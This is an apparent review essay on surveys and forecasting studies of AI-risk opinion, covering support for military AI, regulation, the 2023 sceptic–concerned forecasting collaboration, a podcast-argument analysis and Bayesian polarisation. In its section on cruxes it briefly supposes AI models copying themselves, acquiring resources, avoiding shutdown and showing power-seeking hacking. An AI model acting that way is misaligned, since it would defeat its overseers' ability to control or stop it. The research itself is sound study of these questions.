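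Hawks differed less from other people in their views of the weapon that kills without human intervention. Hawkishness mattered slightly less than age for these views, and moral opposition mattered more than either. Jungherr and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis. The result makes sense, because objecting to machines deciding to kill gives people no reason to object to satellite analysis. The weapon was the least popular of the six uses in every country, though its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The question described it as a defence system, and an offensive one might have been even less popular.

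Many people had no opinion. French respondents answered "cannot assess" about 28% of the time, compared with about 7% for Chinese respondents. People who gave no rating at all tended to be older, female and less educated, and were more opposed to killing by machines. Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, and got much the same results when they left these people out instead.

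These figures don't measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone can consider AI targeting appropriate and also fear that AI will destroy humanity. Many respondents seem to have come close to holding both views, because average agreement that unchecked AI development "could pose existential threats to humanity" was above the middle of the scale in every country, from 4.85 in Italy to 5.65 in France. Jungherr and colleagues treated that fear as a possible explanation of support for military AI, so their results don't show whether hawks fear such threats more or less than doves do.

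### Trust in China, Russia and the United States

If distrust of a rival strengthens the case for racing, people who distrust China should be more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues asked respondents how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. When they averaged the three answers, trust had almost no relation to support for military AI (support fell by 0.02 points for each additional point of trust). In an analysis they had not preregistered, they then examined trust in each power separately in each of the nine countries.

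Distrust of China did not clearly predict support for military AI in any country. Among Americans, the estimated association was almost exactly zero. In Taiwan, which has the most to fear from China, people who distrusted it may have been slightly more supportive, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Italy, Spain and Germany, by 0.04 to 0.05 points for each point of distrust. At that rate, a Finn who didn't trust Russia at all would be only about 0.3 points more supportive than one who trusted it completely. Six of the 27 separate estimates looked meaningful, compared with the one or two that could easily look that way by chance.

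The remaining two were about trust in the United States. Americans who trusted it more also tended to support military AI more (0.06 points for each point of trust), as did British people who trusted it more (0.04). The American result fits the idea that the case for racing depends on what people think of their own government.

The result for China counts against the idea that fear of China drives public enthusiasm for an AI race, but doesn't refute it. Behaving responsibly in the world is a vague standard, and a person might think China is irresponsible in general but likely to keep a particular agreement. The analysis also compares people who are equally hawkish, so if distrust of China increases support for military AI by making Americans more hawkish, the comparison would miss that effect.

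People with more confidence in the international order were slightly more supportive of AI weapons, by 0.10 points for each point of confidence. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people who thought international rules were failing would want these weapons more, as a realist would. Perhaps people in NATO countries regard their armed forces as part of the order they have confidence in, but the researchers didn't ask them about this.

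Average support for military AI differed little between countries, ranging from 4.61 in the United Kingdom to 5.39 in China. Only about 5% of all the variation in support was between countries, and the beliefs and personal characteristics in the model account for roughly half of this 5%. Ranking the countries by hawkishness alone would not match their ranking by support. Chinese respondents were the most hawkish and the most supportive, but Italians, the least hawkish, supported military AI more than the much more hawkish British. These averages are only roughly comparable because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

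### Why people who worry about AI support its military use

Jungherr and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support. The risks they asked about were unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

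They suggest that some respondents may be reasoning as states do in a security dilemma: if AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and other countries are going to use it, their own country should have it too. They cite research by DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2025) linking perceived competition with rivals to support for AI-enabled weapons. Aschenbrenner argues for racing on much the same grounds. Telling people who think this way more about AI's dangers could increase their support for military AI.

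However, the finding has other possible explanations. People who know or think a lot about AI may consider it important in every way, and so give high ratings to its benefits, its risks and its military uses. Others may just tend to choose high numbers. Agreeing with any of the four statements about risk meant more worry, and a high number on the military questions meant more support, so this habit alone would make worry and support correlate. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suspected something similar when Chinese respondents rated every proposal for regulating AI higher than other respondents did. The habit might also explain the odd result for confidence in the international order.

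The finding compares people who see equal benefits in AI. It doesn't mean that people who worry about AI are, as a group, more supportive of its military use, since many of them may also see few benefits in it.

### Who wants regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is closer to the policies debated in discussions of AI risk. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a seven-point scale, and every country's average was above the midpoint.

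Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relation between support for regulating AI and people's position on a left-right scale, which they measured with questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. This scale is close to the division between laissez-faire and government control that Caplan preferred to Sowell's visions. Trust in government and trust in technology companies also had no significant relation to support for regulation.

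Support for regulation was about 0.6 points higher among people over 65 than among people under 35, and about 0.7 points higher among the most educated than among the least educated, when other characteristics were the same. It was also higher among people who thought AI risky and among those who correctly answered three factual questions about it. Age and education therefore predicted support better than politics or trust in institutions did. However, Lundgren and Tallberg had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and the statement that AI "requires regulation" is so broad that someone who wants a ban on superintelligence and someone who only wants labels on fake videos could both agree with it.

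They therefore also asked each respondent to choose between proposals in nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The preferences for government rules and for international rules were only about a quarter as large.

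In this part of the study, a general belief about international politics did make a difference. Lundgren and Tallberg had asked whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. People who agreed preferred international rules for AI, while people who disagreed had practically no preference. This supports the idea that general beliefs about states affect views of AI, though it is unsurprising that people who favor cooperation on global problems also favor it on AI. The question is also about what countries ought to do, so a person could agree and still expect China to cheat.

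People in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the least interested in international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, especially for warfare, and Americans had no clear preference. People in the other five countries favoured international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where people's preferences reflect how well their country is placed to compete. If that is the reason here, a person's opinion of international rules depends on whether their country is ahead as well as on what they think states are like.

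### Trust and support for a ban

The older survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured support for more demanding policies. In mid-2023, months after ChatGPT appeared, 1,099 American adults rated their support for slowing AI development and for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for a slowdown and 4.7 for the bans.

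Bullock and colleagues first tried to predict these answers from age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. These factors explained only 6–8% of the variation. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised the figure to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

In the full model, people who perceived one standard deviation more risk showed 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. The figures were 0.16 and 0.12 for trust in government, and 0.09 and 0.08 for age. Trust in AI companies was associated with less support for a slowdown (−0.14) but had no clear association with support for bans. These effects of trust are about as large as the effect of hawkishness in the military survey, which is roughly 0.18 on the same measure.

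On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. It made a difference only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI. This is because people who trust governments usually trust companies too, which gives them less reason to want AI stopped. People who trust the government but not companies have the most reason to want it to step in. A survey that measured only one kind of trust could therefore miss the effect. Andreessen's argument also depends on whether regulators or companies deserve more trust.

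This may partly explain why Lundgren and Tallberg found no relation between trust in government and support for regulation, but the two surveys also measured different things. Two of Bullock and colleagues' three questions on trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks governments lack that power has little reason to support a ban, even if he thinks officials are honest. Perhaps beliefs about enforcement matter more than opinions of politicians. In the 2025 survey, people who trusted their government more did prefer that the government write the rules rather than technology firms. Even people who trusted technology firms slightly preferred government rules, so Andreessen's opinion of regulators doesn't seem to be widespread.

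Politics also mattered little in the 2023 survey. Conservatives supported bans somewhat more than liberals did, but the two groups did not differ on a slowdown. People with more exposure to AI were less supportive of a slowdown, whereas in the 2025 survey people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. Familiarity with AI and knowledge of it may therefore have opposite effects, although the two surveys asked about different policies, two years apart.

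### Is it a general view of people?

Trust in an AI company is partly an opinion about AI, so testing the arguments about human nature requires data on what respondents think of people in general. These surveys contain little such data. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about trust in other people but left the answers out of their analysis of who supports regulation.

Surveys provide some indirect evidence. In the 2023 survey, people who trusted AI companies more saw less danger in AI, with a correlation of about −0.39. The danger included human extinction and harm to the respondent, other Americans and future generations. When Bullock and colleagues took perceived risk into account, the effect of trust in companies on support for a slowdown fell by about half, from −0.27 to −0.14. People who distrust the companies may see more danger in AI and want a slowdown for that reason. The results would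 fit equally well if people who become convinced AI is dangerous stop trusting the companies that build it.

Correlations between people's judgments of different risks are another kind of evidence. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters how likely they thought 18 harms from AI were. Voters who expected misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, also tended to expect geopolitical harm, such as authoritarian rule or a war between great powers. Those who expected geopolitical harm tended to expect catastrophes like the collapse of civilisation. Most of these correlations were above 0.5.

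A person who thinks badly of people and governments would produce this pattern by applying that opinion to each question. A person who is gloomy about everything, or who tends to choose high numbers, would produce it too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test any general belief that could separate these explanations. They acknowledge that opinions had already shifted in the year before they published, so opinions have probably changed since then as well.

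### What experiments can show

All these links between beliefs and attitudes are correlations. To find out whether a belief causes an attitude, a researcher has to change the belief in a randomly chosen group of people and compare them with the rest.

The 2025 survey asked people to choose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, so the results show that an emphasis on safety makes a proposal more popular. They can't show that internationalism makes people want international rules, because the survey didn't randomly assign people's beliefs. A third factor, such as living in a cosmopolitan city, might cause both.

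In the same experiment, even the order of topics and proposals affected people's answers. Each person saw the three topics in random order. The preference for government over companies was about 4 percentage points stronger on the second topic than on the first, and about 3 points stronger on the third than on the first. The preference averaged only about 3 points overall, so it must have been very weak on the first topic. Respondents also chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, although the proposals were equally attractive on average. This gap of nearly 12 points is as large as the one between safety and innovation.

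Some of this is carelessness, since about 39% of respondents failed a test of whether they had read a question properly. But the main results were slightly stronger among those who passed, and the preference for safety didn't clearly depend on the order of topics. People seem to have firmer opinions about what regulation should achieve than about who should write it.

Wording can also affect support for regulation. According to Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. That message was about jobs, so the result doesn't show whether beliefs about rivals or human nature affect attitudes to AI.

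A simple experiment could test the effect of those beliefs. A researcher could tell a random half of respondents that inspectors had found China keeping an agreement to limit AI, tell the other half that inspectors had caught it cheating, then ask everyone whether their own country should slow down. If trust in the rival matters as much as the models of racing imply, the first group should be much more willing to slow down. The researcher would also have to ask how dangerous respondents think AI is, because trust should make little difference to those who think racing is perfectly safe or certain to end in disaster.

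This would test a belief about one country's behaviour on one issue. A few sentences in a questionnaire are unlikely to change what someone thinks about human nature. To study beliefs that general, a researcher could measure them first and then ask the same people about AI several times over some years. The researcher could then see whether those beliefs predict how people's views of AI change after an event like the attack on Hugging Face.

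## How much of the experts' disagreement comes from worldview?

People who answer a public survey about AI may never have heard the main arguments about its dangers. Experts and experienced forecasters have, but some of their risk estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Two studies have looked for where their reasoning diverges. In one, researchers had opponents argue with each other for two months. In the other, researchers used language models to break down what hundreds of podcast guests had said.

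### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute, ran it in April and May 2023 and published a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

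The two groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

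The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This reduced the ratio between the two groups' median odds from 333 to about 208. The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups did not overlap.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI, not anything the sceptics said. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. This is the study's clearest evidence that a belief about how people and governments behave can change an estimate of AI risk. Yet concerned participants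 often predicted that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, so some of them apparently underestimated how much politics affected their estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups failed to converge because they misunderstood each other. When they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, each group's account of its opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents wrote. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out an important argument from the concerned group, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

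The omission matters because how the problem is framed can greatly change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five independent things each have a 50% chance of going well. If humanity dies out only when all five go badly, the chance of extinction is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If humanity survives only when all five go well, it is about 97%. Two people could agree on the odds of each of the five and still differ by 94 percentage points on the chance of extinction. Sceptics tended to reason in the first way and concerned participants in the second.

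### Where the groups agreed

The sceptical and concerned participants both expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

They also gave similar forecasts for a broader set of harms over a much longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or reduce average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table shows each group's median forecasts. (The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.)

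| When the harm happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Many sceptics considered their own risk forecasts worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk high.

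But the disagreement about this century remained under a broader definition of disaster. The median estimates were 1% and 32% for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed much more about what AI would do by itself than about how people would misuse it, which suggests that the concerned group's worry did not come mainly from a low opinion of people. The concerned group's median forecast for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to a large fall in well-being due to misuse, with a median of 4% compared with 2%.

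Beliefs about people could still contribute to the disagreement about AI acting alone, because someone who expects companies to be careless will expect more accidents. But these forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the concerned group simply had a lower opinion of humanity.

### Differences that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed several broader differences in how the groups thought, including how quickly they assumed the world usually changes. Both groups argued from precedent but disagreed about which precedent AI resembles. Sceptics tended to assume that change is slow, because new technology takes time to develop and even longer to spread. They expected some important tasks to keep needing humans for a long time, as driving has. Concerned participants often started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

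They also disagreed about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. One sceptic, given the alias Blake, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Concerned participants replied that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented, so forecasters have to rely more on reasoning about how AI works.

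The remaining difference was over how well society would respond. Sceptics thought it was misleading to consider AI's abilities without considering how people would respond to them. One of them, Hank, expected people to try to shut AI down if it caused more and more harm. Concerned participants were less hopeful. Teshi called the leading AI companies reckless, and Zoe thought the strategic value of advanced AI would make it harder for countries to agree on safety measures.

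Only this last difference is close to a belief about human nature or international politics. Hank's view resembles the belief that institutions learn from their mistakes, while Zoe worries about the kind of race in which states fear falling behind. One forecast may reflect this difference. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. But the question covered high costs and other obstacles as well as a joint decision to hold back, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from confidence in human restraint.

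Confidence in society's response also depends partly on technical beliefs. People can react to a danger only if they notice it in time, and a sceptic who expects AI to improve slowly will expect more warning. Two people with the same opinion of governments could therefore disagree sharply about how well governments will cope.

### Is it really a worldview?

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether the groups differ in how much they trust long arguments in general. One objected that nobody knows whether concerned participants trust such arguments on every topic or only on AI. If they do so only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to.

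Another commenter suggested that people worried about AI might make long arguments because of the position they are defending. Nothing like advanced AI has ever killed off a species, so a sceptic can appeal to the historical record. Someone who thinks the future will be different has to explain why, and the explanation will probably have several steps. On this account, a superforecaster who became convinced of the danger would start making long arguments too.

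A third commenter thought that explanation was probably right but did not see it as a defence of the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. An argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, the commenter thought, is probably not good enough. The commenter also suspected AI safety researchers of bias, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but superforecasters could be biased too. They earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within a couple of years, and expecting little change may work much better over two years than over eighty.

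In an earlier project, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk from several dangers. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every potential cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, which suggests that the groups differed in more than their views on AI. But the gap was much larger for AI, so a general tendency to expect disaster cannot explain all of it. The experts may also have chosen to study these dangers because they were already worried about them.

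The 2023 collaboration can't separate the effects of worldview from those of training or social circle. Superforecasters are practised at using past frequencies. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants, and others came from the wider effective altruism community. Rosenberg and colleagues also inferred the participants' worldviews from their discussions rather than from a questionnaire. The study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers selected for their disagreement, so it can't show what share of expert disagreement comes from worldview.

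The two groups trusted different people. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what they would think of the risk in 2030 if at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates of it. Concerned participants said they would be much less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, which mattered less to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which is sensible only if they trust the person's judgment.

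### Would events before 2030 settle it?

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion in a disagreement. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be answered by 2030, and made detailed forecasts on the best ones. They judged each crux by how much its answer was likely to reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

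One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. The gap would narrow mainly if the answer was no. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes, so a no would hardly change their forecast. The median concerned participant saw a 25% chance of a yes, and a no would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to about 23%.

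Political questions were mostly even less useful for closing the gap. A question about war between major powers was expected to close it by about 2% for the median pair, and one about AI regulation by almost nothing. Questions about Taiwan and China and about intergovernmental work on AI safety were expected to widen it slightly. Beliefs about politics could still matter. All the concerned participants said they would be less worried if governments adopted a particular package of AI policies. And a war over Taiwan might not change anyone's general view of how states behave, which is the belief that would have to change for the gap to close.

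Logic also partly explains the small numbers. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. If they saw more than a 10% chance of soon putting the risk above 1%, their estimate today would have to be higher than 0.1%. So even a purely factual disagreement could look hard to resolve by this measure if the sceptics were confident enough about the facts in dispute.

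### Breaking down the arguments

Few people can spend eight weeks with their opponents. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied people who in many cases had never met. Their material was the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technology executives and others, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to do most of the analysis:

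1. The models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects.
2. They identified each guest's conclusions and the premises supporting them. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value, and added premises that the guest had left unstated but that the argument needed.
3. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, and checked whether the same person could hold both.
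4. Where nobody could, they looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a root if it did not depend on any other clash in the pair.

At each step, a DeepSeek model and a Claude model worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 of them about existential risk. Among those 209, Koçak and colleagues found 7,477 pairs with at least one clash. They also looked for clashes over jobs and over human relationships, where the debate was largely about AI companions. The table shows the average percentage of root disagreements of each type.

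| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| Forecasts | 25.7 | 47.8 | 10.7 |
| Current facts | 19.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Values | 11.1 | 6.7 | 29.6 |
| Definitions | 4.0 | 0.2 | 10.4 |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots of the disagreement over existential risk. Claims about current facts make up 39% of the premises that guests on both sides used but only 19% of the roots, so optimists and pessimists seem to accept many of the same facts. Values also make up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises. Values matter more in the debate over relationships, where people disagree about whether a bond with a machine can be as good as one with a human. However, that comparison covers far fewer conclusions.

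One pair is Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over superintelligence. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, their disagreement has three sources. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves. LeCun thinks well-behaved AIs could be used against rogue ones, but Yampolskiy says an existential disaster allows no second chance. For the same reason, they disagree about whether people's long history of finding countermeasures to new technology is a useful guide to AI.

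### Beliefs the method could miss

The 11.1% for values does not measure how much of the disagreement comes from worldview. A belief about human nature is usually a belief about what people are like or why they behave as they do, so the models would label it a fact or a causal claim. For example, LeCun's claim that people have no strong reason to give AI a desire to dominate is disputed, and the models labelled it a fact.

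Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments about existential risk by the causes they relied on. Eight guests argued that AI is a tool and that the real danger is what people will do with it. The researchers counted these arguments as optimistic about existential risk because they denied that AI itself was the threat. On the pessimistic side, seven guests feared that a few governments or organisations would use powerful AI to control whole populations. Two people who equally distrust the powerful could therefore be on opposite sides, if one thinks misuse could threaten civilisation and the other cites misuse to dismiss the fear of rogue machines.

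Unstated beliefs are a problem for any analysis of what people say. According to Koçak and colleagues, 76% of the arguments contained at least one unstated premise, and speakers left 42.5% of the value premises unstated. They argue that their method doesn't miss these premises, because it uses models to fill them in on the assumption that the speaker's argument is meant to be coherent. This works when the conclusion wouldn't follow without the missing premise.

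The method works less well for a belief that explains why someone accepts a premise. Suppose a guest expects superintelligence to arrive gradually because he has always found that the world changes slowly, but he mentions only the forecast. His argument is complete without the general belief, so the models would not add it. They would record a root disagreement about the forecast, even though the disagreement comes from his worldview. The summaries make this more likely, because the models kept philosophical background only if the guest used it to support a view about AI. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse the reasoning people express, which may not be the private reasoning behind their opinions.

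Their five types of premise also include no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Marc Andreessen complained that arguments for existential risk yield no testable predictions, and the models gave this disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky a label outside the scheme. The researchers reclassified it as a disagreement about values, but they acknowledge that future work may need to treat such disputes separately. This gap is important because the value of theoretical arguments was one of the main things dividing participants in the 2023 collaboration.

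Koçak and colleagues cite that collaboration as independent support for their finding that moral conflict does not drive the debate, and the two studies do agree on this. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in outlook that were neither moral nor specific to AI, and these could have shaped many of the causal claims and forecasts that the podcast guests disagreed about.

The reliability of the percentages also depends on the language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, from 30 summaries. They found no invented content and accepted 196 without reservation. The researchers had revised their instructions to the models through many rounds of testing, and an earlier version did worse. However, the students did not check whether the models had correctly identified the root of a disagreement between two people, and the 40.1% depends on that step as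 well. All the speakers were also guests on one podcast, whose host tends to ask about science and technology, so military officers or diplomats might disagree about other things.

### Who has been right so far?

If one side's general outlook were more accurate, it might also have made better forecasts of events that have since happened. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The superforecasters expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems.

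Both groups predicted too late a date, and the more worried group was closer. But one question isn't enough to show that worried people are better at forecasting AI. Experts may have predicted the date better because they knew more about the technology, whether or not they were right about the danger. Few short-term questions can separate the two groups because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, they often agreed about near-term developments and still disagreed about extinction.

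Fast progress in mathematics is evidence against the sceptics' assumption that big changes take a long time. It is much weaker evidence about whether an advanced AI would have a reason to kill everyone, or whether governments would stop it. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected very capable AI this century. They were calm mainly because they expected centuries to pass before it displaced humans and doubted that it would want to destroy them.

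The attack on Hugging Face bears more directly on what they disagreed about. It doesn't settle the crux about METR, which requires a finding that models can copy themselves and avoid being switched off. It comes closer to another of the project's questions, whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it had shown power-seeking behaviour, which included autonomous hacking. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to that question to close only about 2% of the gap for the median pair of participants.

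Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much anyone should then trust the more accurate side's forecast for 2100. Most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's researchers, and his colleagues have found that experts do better than simple extrapolation on some kinds of question even over 25 years, though they are much less accurate than over two. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans is 2045, 22 years after the collaboration, and the sceptics' is four centuries after that.

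## Why can the same evidence push people apart?

Two months of argument in 2023 barely narrowed the gap between the sceptical and the concerned forecasters. Shared evidence can also widen a disagreement. Psychologists call it belief polarisation when two people with opposing beliefs see the same data and both become more confident in their beliefs. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that two people can end up further apart even when both follow Bayes' rule, though many psychologists have treated such polarisation as irrational.

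### A laboratory says its model is dangerous

Suppose an AI laboratory announces that its newest model is dangerous. A candid laboratory usually tells the truth. A self-serving one may hide a real danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate the power of a harmless model to attract investors. The table gives invented probabilities of the announcement in each case.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
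|---|---|---|
| Candid laboratory | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-serving laboratory | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Two readers accept all four numbers. Both start with a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, and both think a laboratory's candour is unrelated to how dangerous its model is. But the trusting reader puts the chance that this laboratory is candid at 90%, while the suspicious reader puts it at 10%.

For the trusting reader, the probability of the announcement is:

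- 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 if the model is dangerous
- 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15 if it is safe

The likelihood ratio is 0.84 / 0.15 = 5.6, so her estimate of the danger rises from 50% to about 85%.

For the suspicious reader, it is:

- 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 if the model is dangerous
- 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55 if it is safe

His likelihood ratio is about 0.65, so his estimate falls to about 40%. The two readers agreed about the danger before the announcement and are now 45 points apart. With these numbers, the announcement should make readers more worried if they put the chance that the laboratory is candid above about 27%, and less worried if they put it lower.

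If the laboratory had announced nothing, the suspicious reader should have raised his estimate to about 59%, because a self-serving laboratory is more likely to keep quiet about a dangerous model than about a safe one. Someone who would be equally reassured by the announcement and by silence is not following Bayes' rule, even if he has good reasons to distrust the laboratory.

More announcements could eventually bring the readers' views closer together again. Suppose the laboratory tests the model six times and announces each time that it is dangerous. If the announcements are independent (apart from coming from the same laboratory about the same model), the suspicious reader's estimate that the model is dangerous falls to about 33% after the second and third, but rises to about 56% by the sixth. It rises because a self-serving laboratory with a safe model would make all six announcements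 less than 5% of the time, while a candid one with a dangerous model would do so 53% of the time. Real announcements are rarely that independent, since one marketing department may write all of them.

Evidence from outside the laboratory narrows the disagreement faster. If an outside test has a likelihood ratio of 5 whatever the laboratory is like, a single bad result raises the trusting reader's estimate from 85% to about 97% and the suspicious reader's from 40% to about 77%.

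### When people should move apart

Jern and colleagues give a simpler example. Two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

Suppose people agree on how the factors in a situation are connected and differ only in their starting beliefs. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, they must all move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as a laboratory's candour. When the researchers chose the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each version of the problem, two people moved further apart in roughly 5% to 12% of cases, so the effect does not require carefully chosen numbers.

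The best-known experiment on polarisation may have a similar explanation. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more confident. In one of Jern and colleagues' models, a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. The model assumes that experts' studies usually get the right answer if the experts are right, but that bias makes the results random if they are wrong. Conflicting studies therefore suggest to her that the experts are wrong, and since she expects them to disagree with her, her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%. An opponent with the reverse beliefs goes from 20% to about 12%.

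Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results can't rule out that people reasoned like this. To find out whether people ever do, they asked 417 participants to diagnose a patient using a chart of how common four diseases were and two contradictory test results. In one version, the test that disagreed with the likelier diagnosis pointed to a rare disease, so it was probably wrong and participants should have become more confident in the likelier diagnosis. When participants were also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests gave no reason to prefer either result. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. The researchers call these results "qualified support" for their account.

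The same kind of model may help with political disputes. *Rational Irrationality* applies it to climate change and argues that fitting such models to experimental data can identify what makes people's views diverge.

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst raises an objection that applies to all these models. He points out that under standard Bayesian rules, a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. The suspicious reader obeys this rule. He sees a 45.5% chance of an announcement, which would lower his estimate to about 40%, and a 54.5% chance of silence, which would raise it to about 59%. The weighted average is 50%, where he started, so he can't foresee that the news will make him less worried.

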